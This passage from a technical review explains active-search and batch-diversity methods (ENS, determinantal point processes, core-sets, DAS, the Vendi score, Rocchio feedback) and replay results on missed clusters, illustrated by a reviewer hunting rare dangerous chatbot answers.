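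ENS therefore uses about 50 checks on untouched regions before checking A. It visits about as many untouched regions as the greedy search, so its chance of finding a positive in B is still about 3.6%. Because it visits them first, it has at least 50 checks left after a hit, enough for the rest of B, while the greedy search would have about 25 on average. The value of exploring shrinks as *r* falls, and on the last check the formula reduces to the greedy rule.

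Jiang and colleagues saw the same pattern in practice. After 100 checks of a citation network, ENS had found 31 targets when its total budget was 100 checks, but only 26 when its budget was 900 and it was still exploring. They also ran it on 500 random points in a square, with targets around the centre and the corners, starting from the centre. It checked the edges of the central cluster and some of the corners early, and left many of the likely targets in the centre until late. With 200 checks, it found about 40 more targets than a two-step planner, which hardly ever found any in the corners.

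ENS has weaknesses too. It explores only when that should increase the total number of hits. If A held 500 items instead of 50, there would be no spare checks and ENS would never search outside it. ENS also relies on the model's probabilities, so a cluster that the classifier rates at two in a million adds almost nothing to *V*. The single-batch assumption is exact only if the remaining labels are independent of one another after the next check. Jiang and colleagues suggest that many well-spaced checks may bring a search close to that condition. When the labels are not close to independent, ENS underestimates the value of exploration that would lead to more hits only after several informative results.

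### The hidden treasure

Jiang and colleagues were the first to prove the limit mentioned earlier, that no polynomial-time policy can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best result in every pool. Nguyen and Garnett give the construction behind it in full, with a parameter *m* that sets its size. At *m* = 10 it looks like this:

- The pool has about 1.1 trillion items, and the budget is 2,048 checks.
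- About a million clumps contain 2,048 items each, and exactly one clump, the treasure, is positive.
- A secret set of 1,024 items encodes the treasure's location in 20 binary digits.
- The remaining items are independent of everything else and look exactly like the secret ones.

Each digit depends on ten pieces of information, combined so that any nine reveal nothing about it. A searcher therefore learns nothing from finding a few secret items by chance.

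The optimal searcher has unlimited computing time. Before checking anything, she asks the model, for every possible set of ten other items, how the probability of a clump item would change if they were all positive. Only secret items can change that probability, so she identifies them all. She uses half her budget to read them and the other half to collect the treasure, which gives her at least 1,024 finds. A searcher with limited time has less than one chance in 10^57 of picking a revealing set with any one question. Without the secret, she can expect at most about 260 finds, nearly all of them isolated positives. At *m* = 20, the figures are about 1,100 finds without the secret and more than a million with it.

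Nguyen and Garnett extend the theorem to goals with diminishing returns, such as their logarithmic score. They put each item of the treasure in its own class, so it counts in full as the first find there. All the isolated positives go in a single class, so each additional find adds less. The result holds for any such goal whose value grows without limit.

Both searchers in the proof have a correct model of the pool, and the difficulty lies entirely in the computation. The theorem therefore doesn't cover classifiers that confidently dismiss a cluster. It also doesn't rank practical policies, because it compares each of them with an optimum that nobody can compute. Its hardest pools are enormous (about 10^24 items at *m* = 20) and have a structure designed to defeat inference. In most collections people search, similar items tend to have similar labels, so checking a few items reveals something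 about those around them. Jiang and colleagues leave open which assumptions about a pool's structure would allow a fast policy with a guarantee.

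## Theory: choosing batches of dissimilar items

Under the rules so far, the searcher checks one item, learns its label and then chooses the next. Many searches can't work that way. A laboratory runs many tests side by side, and a company may have ten reviewers reading at once. Sener and Savarese (2017) point out in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* that a single new label has almost no effect on a neural network, and that retraining after every label would take too long. In these cases, the searcher has to pick a whole batch before she sees any of its labels.

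If the reviewer takes the ten items with the highest scores, they will probably come from one place, because items close together share most of their neighbours and so have nearly the same score. In the chatbot example, a conversation with three read neighbours, all positive, scores about 0.75. If she reads one conversation at a time, a miss lowers the scores around it to about 0.60, a second to 0.50 and a third to 0.43, so she may soon do better elsewhere. In a batch, she chooses all ten at about 0.75, before any miss can lower their scores.

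The expected number of hits is the sum of the ten scores, 7.5, no matter how similar the conversations are. The top ten are therefore the right choice for a final batch where only the number of hits matters. But if all ten are rewordings of one question, they will probably all be hits or all be misses, and she would have learned nearly as much from reading just one. The remedies below score the batch as a whole instead of adding up individual scores.

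### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over sets of items that favours sets whose members differ. Physicists first used these distributions to model particles called fermions. *Determinantal point processes for machine learning* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) sets out methods for using these processes in machine learning, for example to diversify search results.

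Put the similarities between items in a matrix *L*, and let *L_Y* be the part of it that covers the items in a set *Y*. Then

$$P(Y) = \frac{\det(L_Y)}{\det(L + I)}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and the denominator makes the probabilities of all possible sets add up to one. For two items with similarity *s*, and ones on the diagonal, the determinant is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & s\\ s & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2$$

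A pair of items with similarity 0.95 gets a weight of 0.0975, while a pair with similarity 0.1 gets 0.99, about ten times as much. If the pair were the whole pool, the process would pick both items 3% of the time at similarity 0.95 and 25% at 0.1.

Quality enters by multiplying each entry of the matrix by the quality scores of its two items. Geometrically, each item is an arrow whose length is its quality, and two arrows point in similar directions when the items are alike. The determinant is the square of the area or volume that the arrows span. For two items it becomes

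$$q_1^2\, q_2^2\, (1 - s^2)$$

Suppose each item's quality is its estimated chance of a hit. Two near-copies with a chance of 0.75 each and a similarity of 0.95 get a weight of 0.031. Replacing one of them with a dissimilar item (*s* = 0.1) that has a chance of 0.30 raises the weight to 0.050, so the process is more likely to choose the varied pair than the two near-copies. The replacement needs a chance of at least about 0.24 to outweigh the near-copies. A replacement from an unread region, with a chance of 0.004, lowers the weight to 0.000009, about 3,500 times less than that of the near-copies. With these quality scores, the process spreads a batch over promising regions but hardly ever selects an item outside them.

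Drawing a random set from the distribution is efficient and exact, but finding the most probable set is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every matrix. Searchers usually build the set greedily, adding whichever item gives the largest determinant. Gillenwater, Kulesza and Taskar write in *Near-Optimal MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes* that the standard guarantee for greedy selection applies only if adding an item never lowers the objective. With ones on the matrix's diagonal, adding an item never raises the objective, and no set is more probable than the empty one, so the searcher has to fix the batch size. The paper's own algorithm is guaranteed to reach at least a quarter of the best value of log det(*L_Y*), provided this logarithm is never negative. Near-copies can make it very negative, which weakens the guarantee. Gillenwater and colleagues suggest filtering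 out such items first.

The determinant is zero for any batch that contains exact duplicates. If similarity is the usual inner product, it is also zero for any batch with more items than the embedding has dimensions. The method can't rank these batches against one another, because they all score zero.

### Covering the pool

Coverage methods ask how well a batch represents everything else in the pool. They rely on diminishing returns for sets, or *submodularity*. A score *f* is submodular if an item adds at least as much to a small set *A* as to any larger set *B* that contains *A*:

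$$f(A \cup \{x\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{x\}) - f(B)$$

A common example is the facility-location function, which adds up, over every item *i* in the pool *U*, its similarity to the closest member of the batch:

$$f(A) = \sum_{i \in U} \max_{j \in A} S_{ij}$$

The searcher builds the batch by repeatedly adding the item that raises *f* the most. This method is also greedy, but each pick maximizes the coverage score rather than the chance of a hit, and no labels arrive between picks. If adding an item never lowers *f* and the empty set scores zero, the batch is guaranteed to score at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible score. This is because the *b* items of the best batch would together close the whole gap between the current score and the best one, so by diminishing returns at least one of them would close at least 1/*b* of it. The searcher's pick closes at least as much,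 so after *b* picks at most (1 − 1/*b*)^*b* of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/*e*.

The 63% refers to coverage, though, and a batch can cover a pool well but contain very few positives. Suppose that conversations in the same group have a similarity of 0.9 and conversations in different groups 0.1. After the first pick, the first representative of a group of 200 adds about 160 to *f*, the first from a group of 40 adds about 32, and a second from any group adds only 0.1. So the method avoids repetition almost completely, but it picks from the largest groups first. If the harmless conversations in the chatbot pool formed 500 groups of about 200, the reviewer's 500 checks would go to one dose error and 499 harmless conversations. The checks would run out before the reviewer reached the 80 stopped drugs or the 40 fasting answers.

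Kothawade, Killamsetty and colleagues (2021), in *SIMILAR*, direct coverage at rare classes instead. Their method needs a small set *R* of known examples from those classes, and picks the batch that shares the most with it:

$$I_f(A; R) = f(A) + f(R) - f(A \cup R)$$

One of their versions for facility location has a particularly simple form:

$$\sum_{i \in R} \max_{j \in A} S_{ij} \;+\; \sum_{i \in A} \max_{j \in R} S_{ij}$$

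The first sum is high when every known example has something close to it in the batch. The second is high when every item in the batch is close to some known example. Suppose the reviewer supplies one dose error and one stopped drug and wants a batch of two. With the same similarities as before, two more dose errors score 2.8, a dose error and a fasting answer score 2.0, and a dose error and a stopped drug score 3.6, so the method picks the last pair. It balances the search among the failure types she already knows but steers it away from new ones.

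This version also allows near-copies once the batch has covered both examples. After that, the first sum hardly changes, and each further dose error adds 0.9 to the second sum, even if it repeats the last one.

Kothawade and colleagues suggest several sources for *R*. People often know from their field which classes are rare, and a test deployment may reveal recurring errors, such as a detector that misses bicycles at night. Until then, they recommend ordinary batches chosen for diversity, for instance with the log-determinant. They calculate similarity from the current model's gradients (the changes that each item would make to the model in training), using the model's best guess as the label. If the model mistakes a dangerous answer for a harmless one, the similarities are based on the wrong label. They describe this dependence on good representations as their main limitation.

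### Core-sets and the farthest item

Facility location adds up similarities, so a small group has little influence on the total. Sener and Savarese use the worst case instead. Their aim is a *core-set*, a small labelled subset on which a model can learn almost as much as from the whole pool. They choose new items *s*¹, given the items *s*⁰ already labelled, to solve the k-centre problem:

$$\min_{s^1:\,|s^1| \le b}\; \max_i\; \min_{j \in s^0 \cup s^1} \Delta(x_i, x_j)$$

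Here Δ is the distance between two items and *b* is the batch size. The chosen items should leave no item in the pool far from its nearest labelled item. The largest of these distances is the covering radius δ.

They support this objective with a theorem. If the model makes no errors on its labelled items, and both the loss and the class probabilities change gradually with distance, then with high probability

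$$\text{average loss over the pool} \;\le\; K\delta + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where *K* depends on how fast they change and *n* is the size of the pool. The number of labels doesn't appear. A label improves the bound only if it shrinks the radius, so a 240th dose error among the others would be worth nothing.

The usual algorithm is farthest-first selection. The searcher finds the item farthest from its nearest labelled or selected item, adds it to the batch, updates the distances and repeats. The resulting radius is at most twice the smallest possible. Let *r* be the radius after *b* picks, which is the distance from the farthest remaining item to its nearest labelled or selected item. The *b* picks and that remaining item are all at least *r* from one another and from the earlier labels. For any other choice of *b* centres, either two of these *b* + 1 items share a nearest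 new centre or one of them is nearest to an old label. In both cases, some item is at least *r*/2 from its nearest centre or label.

Farthest-first selection works very well for the three clusters on a line. With labels at A (position 1) and B (position 4), the farthest item is in C (position 9), so the method picks it first, regardless of the classifier's confidence about C.

But a garbled conversation at position 40 would be 36 from its nearest label, while C is 5 from its own, so the method would pick the garbled one first. A single item can set the maximum distance just as a whole cluster can, and in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, many outliers can be far from the rest of the pool and from one another. *Density Matters* (2023), which adapts core-sets to image segmentation, criticises earlier versions for relying on extreme data points and assigns different covering radii to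 different items.

The objective also doesn't depend on labels or on the probability of a hit. In the two-cluster pool, if all regions are equally far apart, optimizing it would put each of the 100 checks in a different untouched region and never return to A. Even a hit in B would not lead to a second check there, since one label already covers the region. This makes sense for training a classifier on the whole pool, which was Sener and Savarese's purpose, but much less sense for collecting rare cases.

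### Diminishing returns for each class

Nguyen and Garnett keep the chance of a hit and change what a hit is worth. The value of a search is

$$u = \sum_c f_c(m_c)$$

where *m_c* is the number of finds in class *c* and each *f_c* rises ever more slowly. They mostly use the logarithmic scale from their drug-discovery comparison, log(1 + *m*). With a square root, which they also test, the searcher loses interest in a class more slowly, because the hundredth find is still worth a twentieth of the first.

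For a single check, the expected gain from item *x* is

$$\Delta(x) = \sum_c p_c(x)\,\bigl[\log(2 + m_c) - \log(1 + m_c)\bigr]$$

Suppose the reviewer has found 20 dose errors and no stopped drugs. A conversation with a 75% chance of being another dose error is worth 0.035, and one with a 6% chance of being the first stopped drug is worth 0.042, so she reads the second. The weighting can therefore move a search towards weak leads, but a conversation in an unread region, with a 0.4% chance of being a stopped drug, is worth only 0.003. She would need to have found about 270 dose errors before it was worth more than the conversation with a 75% chance of being another one.

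Their policy DAS (diversity-aware active search) therefore looks ahead, in the same way as ENS. To choose each check, the program works as follows:

1. Take an unchecked item and suppose that it has a particular label, either negative or one of the target classes.
2. Update the model as if that label were real.
3. Build an imaginary batch that uses up the remaining budget, adding at each step the item that most increases the estimated value of all finds.
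4. Repeat this for the item's other possible labels, and average the resulting values, weighted by how likely each label is.
5. Do the same for every other unchecked item, check the one with the highest average, and start again with its true label.

In ENS, the best imaginary batch is simply the set of items with the highest chances. Under diminishing returns, the exact expected value of a batch would require going through every combination of labels, so DAS replaces it with

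$$\bar u(X) = \sum_c \log\Bigl(1 + m_c + \sum_{x \in X} p_c(x)\Bigr)$$

This estimate takes the logarithm of the expected count instead of the expected logarithm, and is never too low if the labels are independent of one another. It is submodular, so the greedy batch in step 3 reaches at least 63% of the estimate's highest possible value. The hidden-treasure theorem rules out such a guarantee for the whole search.

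The shortcut's estimate depends only on the sum of the chances in each class, so it ignores whether items are near-copies. For example, if two items each have a 50% chance of being the first find in a class, they are worth 0.55 on average if they are near-copies that always share a label and 0.62 if they are unrelated, but the estimate is 0.69 in both cases. DAS spreads its finds over classes but does not directly penalize near-copies within a class.

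The method also needs a list of the classes. Each check must show which class a positive belongs to, and the model needs a probability for every class, though not an example of each. Nguyen and Garnett started every search from a single known target, and their nearest-neighbour model gives a class with no finds a probability of γ_*c*/(1 + *n*), which is highest where nobody has looked. A reviewer who suspects other failure types could add a class called "anything else", but all new types would then share one logarithm. After 20 fasting answers had been counted in that class, the first example of a fourth type would be worth 0.047 instead of 0.69.

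### The Vendi score

Nguyen and Dieng use a measure that needs no classes, only a similarity function. Put the similarities between *n* items in a matrix with ones on the diagonal, and divide its eigenvalues by their sum to get λ₁, …, λ*ₙ*. The Vendi score is

$$VS = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

The score is 1 if all the items are identical and *n* if they have nothing in common. For two items with similarity *s*, the λs are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. A similarity of 0.95 gives a score of 1.12, and 0.1 gives 1.99. Unlike the determinant, the score doesn't drop to zero when a set contains duplicates.

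The quality-weighted form multiplies the Vendi score by the average quality of the items. Averaging is much more lenient towards unlikely hits than the product in a determinantal point process, as the three pairs from earlier show:

| Chances of a hit | Similarity | Determinantal weight | Quality-weighted Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.031 | 0.84 |
| 0.75 and 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 1.04 |
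| 0.75 and 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.000009 | 0.75 |

Nguyen and Dieng build a batch one candidate at a time, scoring each candidate together with the batch so far and all the positives already found. They prove no guarantee for this greedy procedure, but report that it works well in their experiments. A variant of the score has an adjustable order *q*, and higher values put more weight on diversity.

Including the earlier finds can change the choice. Suppose the reviewer has 20 dose errors, each with a similarity of 0.95 to the others. Adding another of the same kind, with a 75% chance of being positive, gives a score of 1.38. Adding a conversation unrelated to all of them, with a 0.4% chance, gives 1.58. The batch rule therefore chooses the unrelated conversation, which is almost certainly harmless. The candidate counts fully towards diversity before anyone has read it, while its low chance of being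 positive barely changes the average over 21 items. In this situation the rule favours outliers, as farthest-first selection does.

For searches that check one item at a time, Nguyen and Dieng derive a different rule, which picks the item with the largest expected increase in the Vendi score of the confirmed positives. An item contributes only if it turns out to be a hit. Under this rule, the likely dose error has an expected gain of 0.0033 and the unrelated conversation 0.0011, so the reviewer would read another dose error. The unrelated conversation would need about a 1.2% chance of being a hit to be chosen instead.

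### Repetition from one batch to the next

A batch can be as varied as possible and still cover the same groups as the previous one. Suppose ten groups in a pool are far larger than all the others, and the reviewer chooses each batch of ten by facility location alone. Every batch then contains one conversation from each of those ten groups. After 50 batches, she has read 50 conversations from each of the ten and none from any other group.

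Kothawade and colleagues identify this fault in BADGE, a leading active-learning method, which enforces diversity only within the current batch. They correct it by scoring what a batch *A* adds to the items already labelled, *L*:

$$f(A \mid L) = f(A \cup L) - f(L)$$

With facility location, a conversation from a group the reviewer has already sampled now adds almost nothing to the objective, so the second batch comes from the next ten groups. The same correction works for a determinantal point process if the searcher calculates the determinant for the new batch and the earlier items together. The k-centre objective already includes earlier labelled items as centres, and DAS counts earlier finds in each class.

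The searcher still has to decide which earlier items a batch should differ from. Farthest-first selection avoids items similar to anything already checked, whereas Nguyen and Dieng's batch rule avoids only those similar to known positives. The choice matters for the fasting answers because they may lie close to harmless conversations about diets. If the reviewer compares new batches with everything she has read, one such conversation can make the whole area look covered, including the fasting answers. Comparing them only with the dangerous answers she has found leaves the area open to search, but it also leaves every other harmless topic open, so she may read about the same ones repeatedly.

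## Replays on labelled collections: how often clusters are missed and what helps

Theory shows only that a search can miss a whole cluster. Replays on real collections can measure how often this happens, because the researchers already know every label and can count what the search missed.

Some replays measure the recall of the search itself. Others train a classifier on the selected items and measure how many positives it recognises in a separate test set. The two figures can differ widely, as in Silcock and Löwe's hate-speech runs. A classifier can have high recall even when the search selected only a few positives from a very large class.

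### Missed clusters in Reuters news

Schütze and colleagues estimated that about a third of relevant Reuters stories lay in missed clusters after 100 rounds. Velipasaoglu and colleagues repeat the estimate without explaining how they separated one cluster from the next, so it is hard to compare with other results. In their own replay, which they describe in more detail, they split 400,001 stories at random into a pool and a test set, and chose 43 subject categories that each made up between 0.004% and 47% of the stories. For each category, the search started from five relevant and five irrelevant stories drawn at random, then ran for 200 rounds, selecting stories whose classification was uncertain.

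Many of the final classifiers were precise but recognised few of the relevant stories. In one category, every test story that the classifier marked as relevant was relevant, but it recognised only 6% of the relevant test stories. As with Blair and Maron's lawyers, a high share of correct results did not show how much was missing.

A search may have low recall because 200 rounds provide too few labels, even if it missed no clusters. Velipasaoglu and colleagues therefore compared the search's classifier for one category, coded GVIO, with a classifier trained on every available label. The search's classifier recognised 54% of the relevant test stories, and the fully trained one recognised 77%. Missed clusters can explain at most this 23-point gap, because even the fully trained classifier missed 23% of the stories.

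Their remedy provides some evidence that clusters were part of the problem. After round 50, the program chose only among unlabelled stories that contained at least one of ten words characteristic of the stories it had already labelled. It updated the list of words every round. For GVIO, relevant stories were about 15 times as common in this subset as in the whole pool, and the classifier had wrongly dismissed most of them. The restriction raised recall from 54% to about 69%, while precision fell from 83% to about 76%.

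Across all 43 categories, the average relative gain in recall was 5.1%. Recall rose in 19 categories, fell in seven and stayed the same in 17. Four categories, with gains of 28% to 43%, account for over two thirds of the net improvement. The remedy worked best for categories of medium size. It failed for the rarest, with no change in recall in the 15 categories where the ordinary search had labelled the fewest relevant stories. A likely reason is that the word list comes from stories already labelled, so it can lead to another cluster only if that cluster shares vocabulary with them, and a handful of relevant stories provides few useful words.

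### How long a class stays hidden

Tomanek and colleagues followed a missed class through an entire search, using a program that learned to mark names in text. To create a hard case, they combined news reports with biomedical texts so that names of cancers were common, names of people were rare, and no sentence contained both. Words in people's names made up 0.6% of the text. The program started with 20 sentences that contained neither kind of name.

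The program ignored people's names for over 4,000 words when it selected single words for labelling, and for almost 30,000 when it selected whole sentences. In both cases the classifier was confident and wrong about them. Eventually the program selected a few people's names by accident, and then it learned the rare type quickly. But an annotator who was labelling whole sentences and could label only 25,000 words would have ended up with a program that recognised cancers well but didn't recognise people's names at all.

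Randomly chosen starting sentences didn't reliably prevent this, because some sets happened to contain no people. Sentence selection did better than labelling random sentences throughout only when the starting set was rich in the rare type.

Selecting whole sentences for labelling, rather than single words, helped when the two types occurred together. In a real biomedical collection, 26% of the sentences with the common type also contained the rare one. The program started from sentences containing only the common type. It still learned both types at about the same pace when it selected sentences, but learned the rare type late when it selected words. The word and sentence versions also used different classifiers, so the unit of labelling may not explain the whole difference. The effect was weaker in a collection of news texts where the two types were almost equally common, but Tomanek and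 colleagues could not separate the possible reasons.

### Reviews that continue until they have found enough

Lawyers who must hand over all relevant documents in a case often use a greedy method called continuous active learning. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, used simulations to test whether the method misses identifiable categories of relevant material even when overall recall is high. They report that it efficiently achieved high recall for each facet of a topic, and conclude that concern about missed categories is largely unfounded.

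*Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015), by the same authors, describes how a refined version of the method works:

1. Start with one relevant document, or a made-up one based on the description of the topic.
2. Add 100 random documents to the training set and treat them all as irrelevant without reading them.
3. Train a classifier, then discard the 100 random documents.
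4. Have a reviewer read the highest-scoring documents, one in the first round and about 10% more in each later round.
5. Add the reviewer's labels to the training set and repeat until the review has found enough relevant documents.

The random documents give the classifier something to contrast with the relevant documents. Nobody reads them, so they are not a form of exploration. The program assumes they are irrelevant, which is true of nearly all of them when relevant material is rare. It draws a new set each round, so a wrong label doesn't persist.

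The method probably owes much of its success to having no fixed budget. A greedy search that continues long enough uses up its first cluster and then has to select documents from elsewhere. In four topics from a legal search competition, an earlier version needed between 6,000 and 11,000 documents to reach 75% recall. The Reuters searches of Velipasaoglu and colleagues stopped with at most 106 relevant stories labelled, even for a category that covered a third of the collection.

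A reviewer can't copy the stopping rule directly, though, because she has to estimate when her search has reached 75% recall, which the researchers in a replay already know. Cormack and Grossman measured recall separately for each facet, which matters because overall recall doesn't show whether a search missed a small group. Their result covers only the facets they could identify.

### Searching only near known items

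*Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* reports a more surprising result. Its method, SEALS, saves computing time on huge collections by considering only the nearest neighbours of items already labelled, whether positive or negative. This restriction seems likely to produce tunnel vision.

The replays used two image collections, ImageNet and OpenImages. Each search began with five positives and 95 negatives and ended at 2,000 labels. When the program selected the likeliest positives, the share it found was almost the same with and without the restriction:

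| Collection | Concepts searched for | Share of images SEALS considered | Recall with SEALS | Recall when searching everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 450 | 6.0% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OpenImages | 153 | 0.8% | 35.1% | 35.1% |

By these figures, the restricted search did almost as well as an unrestricted greedy search, but that doesn't mean either one reached every cluster. Both missed about 65% of the OpenImages positives, and they may have missed the same groups.

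The paper also measured how well connected each concept was. It linked positives that were near neighbours and recorded what share of a concept's positives belonged to the largest connected group, along with the average number of steps between two members of that group. A few OpenImages concepts show the range:

| Concept | Positives | Share in largest group | Average steps | Recall with SEALS | Recall when searching everything |
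|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartreux (a cat breed) | 147 | 91% | 2.6 | 83.9% | 84.6% |
| Monster truck | 286 | 84% | 2.8 | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Belt | 467 | 41% | 3.3 | 35.2% | 34.9% |
| Stadium | 1,654 | 77% | 5.8 | 10.8% | 9.3% |
| Laugh | 750 | 19% | 6.2 | 6.6% | 8.6% |
| White | 1,494 | 3% | 2.8 | 2.0% | 0.5% |

A greedy search did well on concepts that form one compact group and badly on scattered ones, even though 2,000 labels were enough to cover every positive of any concept in the table. Connection alone isn't sufficient. Most of the stadiums belong to one connected group, but crossing it takes many steps, and both searches found only about a tenth of the stadiums.

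Connectedness also depends on how many neighbours each item is given. In Goodreads book reviews, the largest group contained 28% of the spoilers when each sentence had ten neighbours and 97% when it had 100. Yet the spoilers' average similarity to one another was only 0.004, barely more than unrelated sentences would have, compared with 0.45 for ImageNet concepts. A searcher who saw only the 97% figure might wrongly expect one spoiler to lead easily to the others.

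The SEALS paper acknowledges that a poor embedding can split a concept into disconnected pieces, some of which SEALS may never reach. It suggests that people could notice the gap and supply examples, but this would work only for pieces that someone already suspects exist.

### Why the results differ

The Reuters and legal replays used different selection rules, which may partly explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Velipasaoglu and colleagues selected uncertain items, while Cormack and Grossman selected likely positives. The ImageNet replay tested both rules with the same budget. Searching the whole collection for uncertain items found 57% of the positives and searching for likely positives found 75%, though the resulting classifiers were nearly equal in quality. In OpenImages, both rules found 35%, so the selection rule can't be the whole explanation.

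The label budget should be judged against the number of positives. Each ImageNet concept had roughly 730 to 1,300 positives, so a search with 2,000 labels could find every positive in a compact group and still have labels left. The Reuters searches ended long before they could have found every positive in the larger categories.

How items are represented also matters. The Reuters searches used word counts, so relevant stories with different vocabulary had little in common. The ImageNet embedding came from a network trained on 500 other classes in the same collection, which probably made the unseen classes unusually compact. People searching for unfamiliar chatbot failures may not have such a well-suited embedding. Nguyen and Garnett saw a moderate effect of this kind in searches for fashion images. Their policy DAS scored 14.0 when nearest neighbours predicted the target classes well and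 12.4 when they did so less well.

The starting examples can make up for a poor rule or make it worse. With five random positives, as in the Reuters replay, there is a 33% chance that none comes from a cluster holding a fifth of all positives. For a cluster holding a tenth, the chance is 59%. Outside a replay, the starting examples are rarely random and might all come from one kind of user complaint, much like Silcock and Löwe's lopsided start. SEALS also matched the unrestricted search when it started from 20 or 50 positives and had 10,000 labels, but those results are for whole concepts, not the separate clusters within them.

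### What diverse searches gain and lose

Nguyen and Garnett's experiments offer the most direct comparison of remedies. The table gives average scores over 20 runs on their logarithmic scale, where the first finds in a group add the most to the score. Each search had 500 checks, except those in the collection of photoswitches (molecules whose properties change under light), which had 100.

| Policy | Drug molecules, 4 groups | Drug molecules, 9 groups | Drug molecules, 14 groups | Photoswitches, 29 groups | Research papers, 9 venues |
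|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENS, which aims for the most hits | 10.3 | 13.8 | 17.0 | 5.0 | 32.5 |
| Likeliest hit for each group in turn | 10.9 | 18.7 | 24.9 | 11.7 | 33.1 |
| Highest immediate gain in score | 11.7 | 19.1 | 27.4 | 8.7 | 34.0 |
| DAS, which plans ahead for the score | 13.3 | 23.4 | 31.5 | 13.9 | 34.5 |
| Search for sudden changes in density | 3.5 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 24.6 |

ENS concentrated most heavily on the photoswitches. It scored 5.0, and a search that made 100 finds in a single group would score 4.6, so ENS probably made few finds outside the first group or two. Taking the groups in turn more than doubled ENS's score.

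With nine groups of drug molecules, DAS scored 70% more than ENS but found 35% fewer targets. A greedy policy that took the highest immediate gain on the logarithmic scale was a compromise that needed much less computation. It found 370 targets, 11% fewer than ENS, and achieved a little over half of DAS's improvement in score. The logarithmic scale assigns less value to each further find in a familiar group, so changing how finds are valued can reduce tunnel vision considerably, even without planning.

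Favouring diversity reduced the number of targets found far less among the research papers, where DAS found 434 and ENS found 459, a difference of 6%. Their scores also differed by 6%. Targets made up 31% of that pool, compared with 2% in the drug search, so any policy could find plenty in every group.

Using diminishing returns seems to matter more than their exact form. A version of DAS that used square roots found 304 drug molecules in the nine-group search and scored 21.1 on the logarithmic scale, between the one-step policy and the logarithmic version. With 14 groups it scored 34.0, higher than the version designed for that scale.

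Methods that spread their picks widely but gave too little weight to likely hits did poorly when targets were rare. The density method scored about half as high as ENS in the nine-group drug search, although it nearly matched DAS on photoswitches, where 36% of the molecules were targets. In the image replays, the core-set method of Sener and Savarese, which aims to cover the whole pool, never did better than random sampling.

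These scores don't show how many groups each search missed altogether, because a policy can raise its score either by finding the first member of a new group or by finding more members of a group it has barely sampled. DAS needs a list of the groups, so its results apply most directly to a reviewer who wants balanced coverage of listed failure types, and less to one who is looking for new ones.

### Near-copies and missing labels

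Replays on tidy collections may also understate repetition. The SEALS researchers ran a further test on 10 billion publicly shared images, in which paid annotators labelled the selected images during the search. Selecting the most likely positives had produced good classifiers in the two smaller collections, but it produced poor ones here. The researchers think many of the selected images were near-copies that did little to improve the classifier. They couldn't measure recall because nobody knew how many positives the 10 billion images contained.

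Even a labelled collection may lack many labels. OpenImages has verified labels for only part of its content, and the SEALS replays treated every image without a positive label for a concept as a negative. A search that found an unlabelled stadium would count it as a negative and train its classifier on that wrong label. This may help explain the odd result that, for about 30 of the 153 concepts, a classifier trained on random picks did better than classifiers trained on uncertain items. An adaptive search moves towards unlabelled positives of a rare concept, which random picks seldom include.

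A replay can count a cluster as missed only if somebody has labelled its members, and the labels often come from earlier searches. For one of the text collections that Cormack and Grossman used, assessors had judged only the top results of many search systems, and later users treated everything else as irrelevant. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that such judgements are incomplete, but cite evidence that they still give consistent rankings of search systems. If all the original systems missed a cluster, the replay does not penalise a new search for missing it too, and a search that finds it appears to have wasted checks on irrelevant documents.

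## Retrieval experiments: feedback that amplifies the first results

The classifiers in these replays learned from items that somebody had checked, but a search engine can also revise a query using documents that nobody has read. In *relevance feedback*, the user marks some results as relevant, and the engine rewrites the query to resemble them and searches again. *Pseudo-relevance feedback* skips the marking and assumes that the top-ranked documents are relevant. Both methods aim to find documents that use different words from the query. A greedy search lowers its estimates after a miss, but pseudo-relevance feedback never detects a miss, so a wrong first result influences the next search as much as a right one.

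### Rocchio's formula

The classic rewriting rule, which Rocchio published in 1971, treats the query *q* and each document *d* as lists of word weights:

$$q' = \alpha q + \frac{\beta}{|R|}\sum_{d \in R} d - \frac{\gamma}{|N|}\sum_{d \in N} d$$

*R* contains the documents judged or assumed to be relevant, and *N* contains those judged irrelevant. The new query is the old one, moved towards the average of *R* and away from the average of *N*. Pseudo-relevance feedback usually has no *N*, so the last term drops out.

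Suppose the chatbot reviewer wants conversations about withdrawal from prescribed drugs, but types only "withdrawal", which can also mean taking money out of a bank. The engine scores a conversation by multiplying its count of each word by that word's weight in the query and adding up the results. Here are six invented conversations, with α = 1, β = 0.75 and γ = 0.15:

| Conversation | "withdrawal" | "bank" | "tablets" | Original score | Score if top two assumed relevant | Score if top three judged |
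|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (money) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 14.25 | 6.15 |
| B (money) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 18.75 | 6.15 |
| C (drugs) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6.5 | 10.85 |
| D (money) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 2.05 |
| E (money) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6.75 | 0 |
| F (drugs) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6.75 |

The first two results happen to be about money. If the engine treats them as relevant, "withdrawal" gets a weight of 3.25 and "bank" 2.25. D and E then overtake C, although E doesn't contain the word she typed. A and B are still the top two results, so repeating the step produces the same query.

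If the reviewer instead reads the top three and marks only C as relevant, the weights become 2.05 for "withdrawal" and 2.25 for "tablets". The weight for "bank" is negative, and engines commonly set negative weights to zero. F rises from joint last to second, although it does not contain "withdrawal".

### Drift and narrowing

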